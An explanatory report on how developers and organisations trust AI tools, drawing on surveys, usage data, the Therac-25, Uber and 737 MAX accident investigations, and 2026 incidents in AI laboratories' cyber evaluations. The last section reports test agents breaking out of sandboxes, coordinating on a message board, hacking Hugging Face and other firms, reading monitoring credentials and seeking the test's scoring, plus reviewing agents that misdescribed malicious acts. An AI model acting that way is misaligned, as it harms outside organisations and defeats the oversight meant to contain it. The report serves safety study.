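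In Sonar's survey, 38% of respondents found AI-generated code harder to review than a colleague's. In a 2026 survey of 28,945 developers by JetBrains, which also sells programming tools, 58% reported spending more time reviewing AI output, according to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026). Among developers with one or two years' experience, 60% thought AI's solutions were better than their own, compared with 47% of those with at least 16 years. Both groups could be right, since beginners write worse code, but beginners are also less able to spot faults in code better than their own.

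There is less evidence on engineers outside software. *How developers and engineers are learning to work with AI* (Buntz, 2026) describes a survey by the website Omni Calculator of 403 American engineers and engineering students, 86% of whom used AI in their work or studies. Of those users, 93% thought it had saved them time. Developers in METR's first trial also thought AI had saved them time, but it had slowed them down.

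### Optimism is not trust

Discussions of trust often cite surveys that compare AI experts with the public, although most of the questions in those surveys are about something else. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts, whom it found through AI conference programmes. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. On AI's effect on how people do their jobs, 73% of experts and 23% of the public were positive. Stanford University's *AI Index 2026* also reports this 50-point gap, but takes it from Pew, so it is not a second measurement.

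These answers measure what people expect a technology to do to a country, not whether they trust a particular system. An engineer can be sure that AI will improve medicine by 2045 and still refuse to release this year's triage model. Someone else may fear AI's effect on jobs because her coding assistant works so well.

Pew came closer to measuring trust when it asked about the companies that build AI. It found that 55% of experts and 59% of the public had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Experts at universities were more doubtful than experts at private companies. People in companies may know more about the precautions their employers take, or they may be inclined to think well of their own work, and the survey results don't show which. None of these questions measured how far respondents would depend on a particular system for a particular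 purpose, which people must judge when they decide whether to release it.

### Accepting a suggestion is not trusting it

Many software researchers have measured trust by how many of an assistant's suggestions developers accept, instead of asking about their attitudes. Baltes and colleagues object to this. They point out that employees of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which have a commercial interest in developers adopting such tools, co-wrote some of this research. They also searched 2,670 papers from leading software engineering conferences and journals, published from 2022 to 2024. Only 58 mentioned trust in the title or abstract. Of those, three defined it and one used an established model of it.

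Their main objection is that acceptance is a form of reliance, which depends on more than trust. A developer may accept code she doubts because a deadline is near, or rewrite code she believes is correct because she dislikes its style. The acceptance rate also can't show whether trust is calibrated, since accepting 90% of suggestions is reasonable if 90% of them are good but reckless if only half are.

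The confusion can affect how developers judge a tool. Baltes and colleagues mention a dashboard that showed developers their own acceptance rate for GitHub Copilot and helped them align their expectations with Copilot's ability. The rate is useful for this if developers accepted code because it was good. But a developer who accepted most suggestions because she was busy would also see a high rate, and might take it as evidence that the tool is reliable.

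Baltes and colleagues note an argument that acceptance rates can still stand in for trust when researchers compare two versions of a tool under the same conditions, since deadlines and habits should then affect both versions equally. Questionnaires also have a weakness, because answering one involves no risk. Baltes and colleagues therefore recommend combining several measures, including questionnaires that other researchers have validated by testing whether they measure what they are meant to. Such questionnaires already exist for how people perceive another party's ability, benevolence and integrity, and for a person's general tendency to trust.

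Software engineering has also produced its own framework, called PICSE. In 2023, Johnson and colleagues interviewed engineers about what affects their trust in software tools and sorted the answers into five groups: personal, interaction, control, system and expectations. "Control" covers how much say the engineer has over what the tool does. Baltes and colleagues cite PICSE as a case where the field invented a framework instead of building on established ones, and nobody had validated a questionnaire based on it.

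Choudhuri, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2025), in *What Needs Attention?*, set out to do that. They surveyed developers at Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub in February and March 2024 and kept 238 of 343 responses after removing incomplete and careless ones. They used PICSE to ask about possible causes of trust, and tested statistically whether its questions fit the groups Johnson and colleagues had put them in. To measure trust itself, they used four questions from the Trust in Explainable AI scale (TXAI), which other researchers had already validated.

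Higher trust was associated with the quality of the tool's output (including its safety and security), the tool's practical and educational value, and what Choudhuri and colleagues call goal maintenance, meaning that the tool keeps working towards what the developer is trying to achieve. Developers who trusted the tools more also intended to use them more, and those who intended to use them more reported using them more. Their intentions also depended on how they felt about risk, how confident they were with computers compared with their peers, and whether they enjoyed using technology for its own sake.

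Two people with the same opinion of an assistant may therefore use it to very different degrees, which supports Baltes and colleagues' case against inferring trust from use. The survey also found that developers considered output quality and goal maintenance, both important for trust, to be among the tools' weaknesses.

These correlations come from a single survey, so they can't establish causation. For example, a developer who already likes an assistant may rate its output more generously. The respondents also worked for companies that sell Copilot and received the survey through their team leads. Even a validated scale measures only how much people trust a tool. The researchers would have needed to examine the code to find out whether the 238 developers trusted it too much.

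### Letting an agent act without approval

Usage records don't depend on what people are willing to tell a researcher. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, normally asks permission before it changes a file or runs a command, but users can let it proceed without asking. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%.

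Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. This is compatible with the rise in automatic approval, because users who no longer approve each action have to interrupt the agent to stop a step they dislike, while beginners can refuse it when asked. The experienced users had apparently moved from authorising the agent's actions to watching them.

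Watching an agent takes less time and may work well for code, because a developer can usually undo a bad edit, but it works less well for actions that nobody can undo. If an agent starts deleting patient records, some are already gone by the time an engineer interrupts it.

The figures don't show that experience makes any particular person more trusting. People who found the agent unreliable probably stopped using it long before their 750th session, so the experienced group consists of those it suited. Some users may also have turned off the requests because they found them tedious. Others may have done so because they ran the agent on an isolated computer, where it could do little damage, and trusted the isolation more than the agent.

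Anthropic has also studied its own staff, who are unusual because they both build and use the same AI. For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53. They used Claude in about 60% of their work on average, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only between 0% and 20% of it. Some took "fully delegate" to mean that the work needed no checking, and others that it needed only a light check, so the share they would leave entirely unchecked was probably even lower.

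Their answers are what one would expect of people who use a tool with care, delegating what is easy to check and staying involved in the rest, though they could also be read as a warning from the people who know the model best. The models of August 2025 are now old, so the percentages may be out of date. The study also can't show whether staff were right about which tasks were safe to delegate, because it compared their opinions with their habits and not with the number of mistakes.

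### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed record of how checking changes as reliance on AI grows comes from a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within a year, measured by merged *pull requests* per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before the team merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

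The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, and by the end about 90% were labeled as AI-authored. To estimate how much of the rise was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting it with that of developers whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is a 46% gain, smaller than the raw doubling. This estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI.

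The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

Percentages show only part of the change because the total number of pull requests was growing so fast. The table applies them to a starting volume of 100.

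| | At the start | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **A person reviewed it and commented** | 39 | 65 |
| **A person approved it without comment** | 50 | 146 |
| **No person reviewed it** | 11 | 99 |
| **Total** | 100 | 310 |

The company's reviewers commented on more pull requests than before and approved almost three times as many without comment. The number of pull requests that no person had reviewed still rose roughly ninefold.

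Quality did not obviously suffer. The company merged 85% of pull requests, down from 91%, but AI-authored ones were about as likely to be merged as others of similar size by the same author in the same month. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, became a slightly smaller share of all pull requests, though their number per developer rose. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

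He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and they are right not to claim more. Merge rate is a poor measure of quality when reviewers have become more lenient. People revert code only when they notice a fault, and they were looking at less of the code. For example, nobody would revert the function that returns made-up normal temperatures until it caused trouble, perhaps after the study had ended.

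The company may not have trusted AI-written code more than other code. Among pull requests from the same author in the same month, those written by AI were as likely as the others to get a human review, received about 9% more comments after the target was set, and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging. Reviewers seem to have given them slightly more attention. Human review declined because there was too much code to review, and the company responded by sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

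This was one company, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and a public target, so others may differ. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares human review of merged pull requests across many code repositories. In 332 of the busier repositories, people reviewed AI pull requests less often than other pull requests, typically by 8 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor left no consistent gap, so a few prolific users of AI may account for much of the difference.

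### When relying on a tool you distrust makes sense

Low trust and heavy use are compatible because a developer can benefit from a tool without trusting it. Suppose a developer needs an hour to write a function by hand. An assistant writes one in 5 minutes, she needs 15 more to check it, and it is wrong 30% of the time. If her check catches every error and she then writes the function herself, the task takes 20 minutes plus 30% of an hour, or 38 minutes on average. She saves 22 minutes even though she is right to distrust the assistant. It would save her time on average as long as it was wrong less than two thirds of the time.

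Answers to the 2026 Stack Overflow survey fit the idea that developers use AI more where they can easily check its output. In Ardan Labs' summary, the most common use was generating code in areas developers already knew (69%), where they can check it quickly. Fewer (50%) used it to understand an unfamiliar code base, where checking is harder.

The calculation changes if the assistant improves until it is wrong only one time in twenty. Always checking then takes the developer 23 minutes per task on average, while never checking takes 5 minutes plus a 5% chance of losing time to an undetected error. Skipping the check saves time on average as long as such an error loses her less than six hours. That is probably true for a script she will run once, but skipping the check is clearly not worthwhile for the triage software, because an error may delay the treatment of a sick child.

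But, as with the release of the triage model, the person who decides may not be the one who suffers the consequences. Baltes and colleagues point out that the problems caused by a bad suggestion usually appear late and fall on reviewers, security teams and users, while the developer gets credit for finishing quickly. The developer may have left the company by then.

Relying on a distrusted tool is therefore reasonable when checking takes less effort than doing the work, when somebody actually checks, and when the person who decides how much to check considers everyone's losses. Some developers also have little choice. He et al. cite the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, which fired engineers who did not adopt AI tools. AI use at such a company is evidence of what its managers want and reveals little about how far its engineers trust the tools.

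Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, called developers' scepticism an important safeguard as agents become more autonomous, according to @IT's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」* (2026). Scepticism is a safeguard only if it leads people to check the code, and at least 48% of Sonar's respondents had doubts about AI code but did not always check it.

Many developers may accept AI code they have little trust in because they trust their team's tests and reviewers to catch the mistakes. Baltes and colleagues call this "trust laundering". It can be sound engineering if the tests are good and the reviewers have time. At He and colleagues' company, reviewers had twice as much to review as before, and AI tools did much of the reviewing. In the 2026 Stack Overflow survey, 58% of respondents used AI to write or improve tests. If an agent writes code that fills in a normal temperature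 for every patient with no recorded temperature, it could also write a test confirming that the code does this, and the code would pass.

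## Accident investigations of automated systems

Surveys and usage logs show how far developers rely on their tools, but they seldom record who was hurt when that reliance was a mistake. Accident investigators start from the harm and trace the decisions that allowed it. They can often obtain test results, internal messages and sworn testimony that few companies would share with an interviewer.

Three well-documented cases involve a radiotherapy machine, a self-driving car and an airliner. Only the car used machine learning. The builders of all three relied on something they had not properly tested, and did without a safeguard that might have prevented the deaths.

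### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, made by the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated cancer with radiation from an electron accelerator. Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25 machines gave six patients massive overdoses. No official body investigated the whole series, so Leveson and Turner reconstructed it from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

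For tumours near the skin, the machine used magnets to spread a beam of electrons over the treatment area. For deeper tumours, it fired a beam about a hundred times stronger at a target that produced X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter absorbed much of the energy. A turntable moved the equipment for each treatment into the beam. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could receive a huge dose.

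An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical *interlocks*, devices that block a dangerous action until conditions are safe. Both worked regardless of what the computer did. On the Therac-25, AECL left much of this protection to software.

AECL had some grounds for confidence. Parts of the software came from earlier machines, and the company said it had tested and used the system for years. At a meeting of hospital users, its quality assurance manager said the system had been tested for 2,700 hours, then conceded under questioning that he meant hours of use. By the rule of three, even if those 2,700 hours had passed without a dangerous failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about one in 900 hours.

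In 1983 the company analysed the machine with a *fault tree*, a diagram that works back from an accident to the failures that could cause it. The analysis assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and left out any that remained. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ and the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹, without justifying either number. If the first was a probability per hour, supporting it by testing would take about 34 million years of operation without a failure.

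After the accidents, AECL's new analysis used a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour for software failures in general, based on the software's record. Leveson and Turner objected to that figure too, arguing that giving every software failure the same rate is like assuming that all the parts of a car fail equally often.

Injury reports gave AECL several chances to revise its opinion. A typical single treatment was about 200 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation.

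| Accident | Injury | AECL's response |
|---|---|---|
| **Marietta, Georgia, June 1985** | An estimated 15,000 to 20,000 rads; the patient lost a breast and the use of an arm | Told the hospital's physicist that the fault he asked about was not possible |
| **Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985** | An estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads; severe hip damage before the patient died of cancer | Blamed a switch, though it could not reproduce the fault, and modified the machines |
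| **Yakima, Washington, December 1985** | Burns and a chronic ulcer | Wrote that neither the machine nor an operator's error could have caused the injury |
| **Tyler, Texas, March 1986** | An estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads; the patient died five months later | Reportedly said an overdose was impossible and suggested an electrical problem |
| **Tyler, Texas, April 1986** | Fatal brain injury within three weeks | Reproduced the fault once the hospital's physicist had explained how |
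| **Yakima, Washington, January 1987** | Perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86; the patient died in April | Found a different software fault |

AECL's customers came to share its confidence. After modifying the switch system, the company told hospitals that its analysis showed safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000. When a patient at Yakima developed striped burns three months later, the staff ruled out an overdose partly because of that claim. They X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. Leveson and Turner think the software probably caused the Hamilton overdose, in which case the modification had not fixed the cause.

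The staff at Tyler worked out what caused one fault. An operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons within about eight seconds. The software was still setting the magnets and did not register the correction, so the machine combined the turntable position for electrons with the beam settings for X-rays. The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose reading that was too low, because so much radiation had overwhelmed the detectors. The operator pressed a key to continue, as she did after the machine's frequent harmless stoppages, and the machine turned the beam on again.

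At first, AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault because they typed too slowly. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, had to practise before he could reproduce it at will. The software was most dangerous when used by its most experienced operators, because they typed fast enough to trigger the fault, and a test by anyone slower would have missed it.

The Therac-20 contained the same fault. A physicist in Chicago noticed that fuses on his machine kept blowing whenever a new class of students arrived, and traced this to the odd ways the students edited the settings. The Therac-20's circuits stopped the beam from turning on, so an error that killed two people in Texas was only a nuisance in Chicago. The older machine's good safety record was therefore partly due to its hardware, which AECL did not carry over with the code. Leveson later described this in *Medical Devices* as confusing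 reliability with safety. The Therac-25 software had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone.

Leveson and Turner concluded that overconfidence in the software, missing interlocks, unrealistic risk assessments and poor follow-up of reported incidents all contributed to the Therac-25 overdoses. They warned against blaming a single bug. The second Yakima accident supports that warning because it had a different cause. A counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, which made the software skip a safety check. In 1985, before four of the six overdoses, the Canadian authorities and a consultant to the Hamilton clinic asked for an independent check on the turntable's position. AECL eventually added hardware interlocks under pressure from regulators and users.

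### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when a Volvo driven by Uber's experimental software hit and killed her. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

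The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, while travelling at 45 miles per hour. It covered more than 100 metres in that time, and a car braking hard from that speed on a dry road can stop in about 30 metres. But the software classified her first as a vehicle, then at various times as an unknown object and a bicyclist. According to *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, each change reset the software's record of her movement, so it didn't recognise that she was walking into the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks.

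An ordinary accuracy test could easily have missed this problem. Labeling a woman pushing a bicycle as a "bicyclist" is a minor error, and a test that scored each image separately would not have measured the effect of the repeated label changes.

With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. It then waited one second before responding, a delay Uber had added so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently. Uber had also designed the software not to brake hard if braking could only soften a crash, not prevent it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. Hard braking takes roughly 15 miles per hour off a car's speed every second, so even a late attempt could have made the impact much less severe.

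The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber's modifications switched it off whenever the experimental software was driving. Uber said this was because the two systems were incompatible, Streetsblog USA reports. The NTSB found that Uber had not fully replaced what it disabled. When Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system working, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

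That left the operator to prevent a crash. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, while its rival Cruise used two, according to Fortune (2019). The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. The NTSB judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

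The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising operators weakly and failing to deal with *automation complacency* (people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works). It attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. The unit running the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. The board also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

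Uber's engineers distrusted their software enough to restrict its emergency braking. But they trusted the operator too much, expecting her to stay alert through long stretches when nothing went wrong. Cameras in the cars could have shown whether operators did, but the NTSB found that Uber rarely checked. The delayed response and the disabled Volvo system both made the operator more important, and Uber then removed the colleague who might have told her to put the phone away.

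After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and the Volvo's braking, and began monitoring operators' attention as they drove. It also told investigators that its new software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is encouraging, but it resembles rerunning a failed test case after fixing the fault, because Uber already knew where the pedestrian would be.

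### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

MCAS followed a fixed rule and was not AI. In certain flight conditions, when a sensor reported that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, the software moved the horizontal tail to lower it. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, writes that nearly all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements rather than coding mistakes. MCAS fits that description because it did what Boeing had specified. The case is relevant to AI because the errors were in assumptions about sensors and people, which validators have to judge whether or not the software learns.

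Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and respond correctly within about four seconds. Such assumptions were common in the industry. Boeing also ran simulator tests, but a 2019 NTSB report on Boeing's assessment of the system found that they reproduced the unwanted tail movement without the sensor failure that caused it. A real sensor failure also set off a shaking control column and warnings about speed and altitude. The test pilots therefore had only the tail movement to deal with, while the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crews had to work out which of several warnings mattered.

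Boeing also had evidence against its assumption. In 2020, a US House committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a 2012 simulator session and had considered the result catastrophic.

Certification rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe. Boeing expected pilots to cope with a false activation of MCAS in normal flight, so it did not rate one as catastrophic. MCAS could therefore depend on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft carried two. During development, Boeing also extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit on each tail movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The pilots' manual did not describe MCAS.

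On the Lion Air aircraft, a wrongly calibrated replacement sensor read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's investigators concluded in 2019 that the assumptions about pilots' responses were incorrect, even though they were consistent with industry guidelines. This is more troubling for a validator than a finding that Boeing had broken the rules, because a validator who checks only for compliance would accept the same assumptions.

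The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the aircraft, delegates much of its checking to the manufacturer's own engineers. These engineers know the design far better than most officials could, but their salaries and careers depend on the company whose work they approve. The House committee found several instances in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew of safety concerns and did not pass them on. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. Rules on independent verification are meant to prevent this, but even an engineer under no pressure may share her colleagues' assumptions about how pilots behave.

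Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for about 20 months. Boeing used existing technology to change the plane's MCAS flight-control software so that it compares both angle-of-attack sensors, activates only once for each event and never overpowers a pilot pulling on the controls.

### Hindsight, selection and motive

Readers of an accident report already know the outcome. In a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, people read about little-known events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas, and judged how likely various outcomes had been. Those who were told the true outcome rated it as more likely than those who weren't. In the same way, the Marietta physicist's question to AECL in 1985 now looks like an obvious warning, but the company's quality assurance manager later remembered "some rather odd questions".

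One way to avoid hindsight bias is to criticise people only for what they could have known at the time. AECL's figure of 10⁻¹¹ lacked support when it was written down, and that criticism would hold even if no patient had been hurt. Boeing's ten-second result was available six years before the first crash. It is less fair to blame AECL for suspecting the switch at Hamilton, because its engineers found real weaknesses there, although they should have kept looking.

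Selection bias is hard to correct for in accident reports because they cover only failures. Leveson reports that in every software-related accident she had investigated or read about over 30 years, somebody had used a probabilistic risk assessment to convince decision-makers that the accident could not happen. But if 95% of all safety-critical projects produce a reassuring assessment, about 95% of accidents will follow one even if the assessments do no harm. To show that the assessments are dangerous, a researcher would also need to know how many projects with such assessments never had an accident.

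The Therac-20 case partly overcomes this problem, because the machine had the same fault as the Therac-25 and hurt nobody. Leveson also describes a success, the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which bases safety decisions on verifiable evidence and does not accept probabilities of future events. Before the programme began in 1963, the Navy lost a submarine about every three years. Over the next 54 years it lost none of the submarines in the programme, compared with about 18 expected at the earlier rate. Submarines and their maintenance also improved in that time, so the ban on probabilities can't explain the whole improvement.

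Even a complete set of records may not show why people left out a safeguard. In discussing the Therac-25's missing interlocks, Leveson and Turner note that companies may decide such devices are not worth the expense, or may trust software more than hardware. They had no access to AECL's internal discussions and could not say which applied. Uber's reason for using one operator is also unclear. The NTSB acknowledged that a new tablet interface had made monitoring simpler, but one operator also costs less than two.

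The evidence of commercial pressure is strongest for Boeing. The House committee found that the company had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots to train for the MAX in a simulator, which gave Boeing a reason to present MCAS as a minor change. In a 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them of fraud the following year. An engineer under pressure may still be sincere, since someone who needs a test to succeed may honestly find a weak result convincing.

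Which remedies would work depends on whether people fail to see a danger or know about it and release the system anyway. Teaching managers to judge evidence better does little good if they already know. A duty to report hazards can expose what managers conceal, but it doesn't help when an engineer sincerely sees no hazard. The Therac-20's interlocks would have stopped the beam in either case.

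## Incidents and staff warnings at AI laboratories in 2026

AI laboratories usually test whether a model can break into computers before they release it. Staff run these tests without some of the safeguards that customers' versions have, to measure what the model itself can do. They therefore rely heavily on the test environment to keep the model away from real systems. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all broke into other organisations' systems during such tests.

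Staff had trusted their test environments, their contractors' setups, their monitoring and, to some extent, the models' restraint. Most of the evidence about what went wrong comes from the companies, and each chose what to publish, so it is weaker than an NTSB report.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to find a weakness in a piece of software and use it to retrieve a hidden string of data. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

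OpenAI's engineers had relied on isolating the agents from the internet and from one another. Each agent worked in a *sandbox*, a virtual computer that was meant to keep it off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had "tested and validated" the sandbox. The agents still got around both kinds of isolation through a shared service, partly by using flaws that OpenAI had not known about. They were looking for attacks that the engineers had not thought of and so could not have tested for.

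METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. But the agents' failures were not independent, because once one agent had found a way out, others could read about it. A team that tested agents one at a time could not have seen what hundreds would do together.

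The test also gave many agents tasks they could not complete. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, and that 93% of the tasks they discussed on the message board were among the 198 unsolved ones. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would be scored. Most of them already had an answer that OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted, so they gained nothing from the attack.

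### When OpenAI's staff found out

In its technical report, OpenAI gives dates for what the agents did and how staff responded.

| Date in 2026 | What agents were doing | What staff knew or decided |
|---|---|---|
| **Late May** | Leaving each other messages and reaching the internet | An internal team saw instances of both |
| **27 June** | Probing OpenAI's research network during an ExploitGym test | After an alert, on-call staff traced the activity to the test and advised that it did not need to stop |
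| **4–7 July** | Overloading the shared service until it failed | Responders found that someone had taken control of the service, closed the known gaps and let the tests resume |
| **8–13 July** | Setting up a new message board, then attacking Hugging Face | Staff did not know about the attack |
| **16–17 July** | Trying to get further into OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face announced the breach; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
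| **19–20 July** | Gaining control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | A new alert led staff to connect their agents with the breach |

On 17 July, OpenAI was checking whether it had been a victim of an attack. Three days later, it learned that its own agents had carried out the attack. A team at the company had first seen agents reach the internet about eight weeks before that discovery.

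Before the decision of 27 June, the on-call staff already had evidence that the isolation had failed. They had traced the activity to a message board, so they knew that agents meant to work alone were communicating. The decision may have seemed more reasonable at the time than it does in hindsight, because the agents' task was to hack software and an alert about hacking might have looked like a sign that the test was working.

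OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Their repairs happened to delete the agents' messages, but agents set up a new board the day after the tests resumed.

OpenAI's two August accounts differ slightly on how much blame the company accepts. The technical report says early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post uses "should" instead of "could". For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default from June, when staff needed a reason to stop the test.

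### Monitoring that was not running

OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of misbehaviour. It used them on many training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate is plausible, but like Uber's claim about its new software, it comes from rerunning a failure the company had already studied.

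OpenAI also found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. At that rate, about 7 agents would have joined the July attack instead of 700. Even 7 might have been too many, because the agents copied each other's discoveries.

The agents read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A monitoring tool is a poor second layer of defence if the agents it monitors can obtain its credentials.

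Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, argues in *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) that laboratories' published safety tests may not represent how their models have been used, because models often run inside the company without the usual safeguards. He suggests that this may have contributed to some of the incidents, but does not name one. At OpenAI, at least, staff who knew how safely a model behaved for customers had little reason to expect it to behave the same way in these tests.

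### What outside investigators could check

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They reviewed about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and questioned nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and the investigation did not cover the company's response to the incident. METR therefore provides independent evidence of what the agents did, but the only account of why staff let the tests continue comes from OpenAI.

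METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions without disclosing it. They also acknowledge considering whether the report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, which affected some drafting and redaction decisions. Few validators admit so openly that they depend on the company they are examining. The investigators stand by their conclusions.

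The records were too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another described a malicious act so mildly that its summary was misleading. METR noticed that the reviewing agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agents under review, and could not rule out that the reviewing agents had lied. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but had to trust the model they were investigating for the rest.

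### One error at four laboratories

OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the breach on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own security tests, and within a day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in.

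Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the Israeli security company that ran the test environment. Neither company realized this. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every connection before the tests and monitoring the logs during them would have helped reveal the mistake sooner.

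Spot checks of the runs would probably have missed the fault. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and found that six had caused the three incidents. An engineer who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six, and would have had to read about 15,000 for an even chance. But anyone who tried to connect to a website from one of the misconfigured machines could have discovered the fault at once.

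Other laboratories had made the same assumption. In early August, Meta said one of its models had hacked another company after an error by Irregular gave the model internet access, CTV News reports. Google's Gemini broke into three companies, also because of a testing partner's misconfiguration, according to *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026). OpenAI also disclosed an incident in one of Irregular's tests. This was separate from the Hugging Face breach, which began in an environment OpenAI ran itself.

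Anthropic had hired outside testers partly to get independent assessments. The testers were independent of Anthropic, but the four laboratories' tests were not independent of each other, because one contractor's mistake affected them all. A safety officer who was reassured that other leading laboratories used the same contractor would have been counting one piece of evidence four times. Balayn and colleagues' interviewees reasoned similarly when they trusted a service because other organisations did.

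Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure. In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, he says the models had not defeated any safeguards, since the isolation had never been set up as intended, and that the fix was simple and took less than a day. He has published few technical details, so outsiders can't check his account. In August the company also declined to say whether the fault had affected other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

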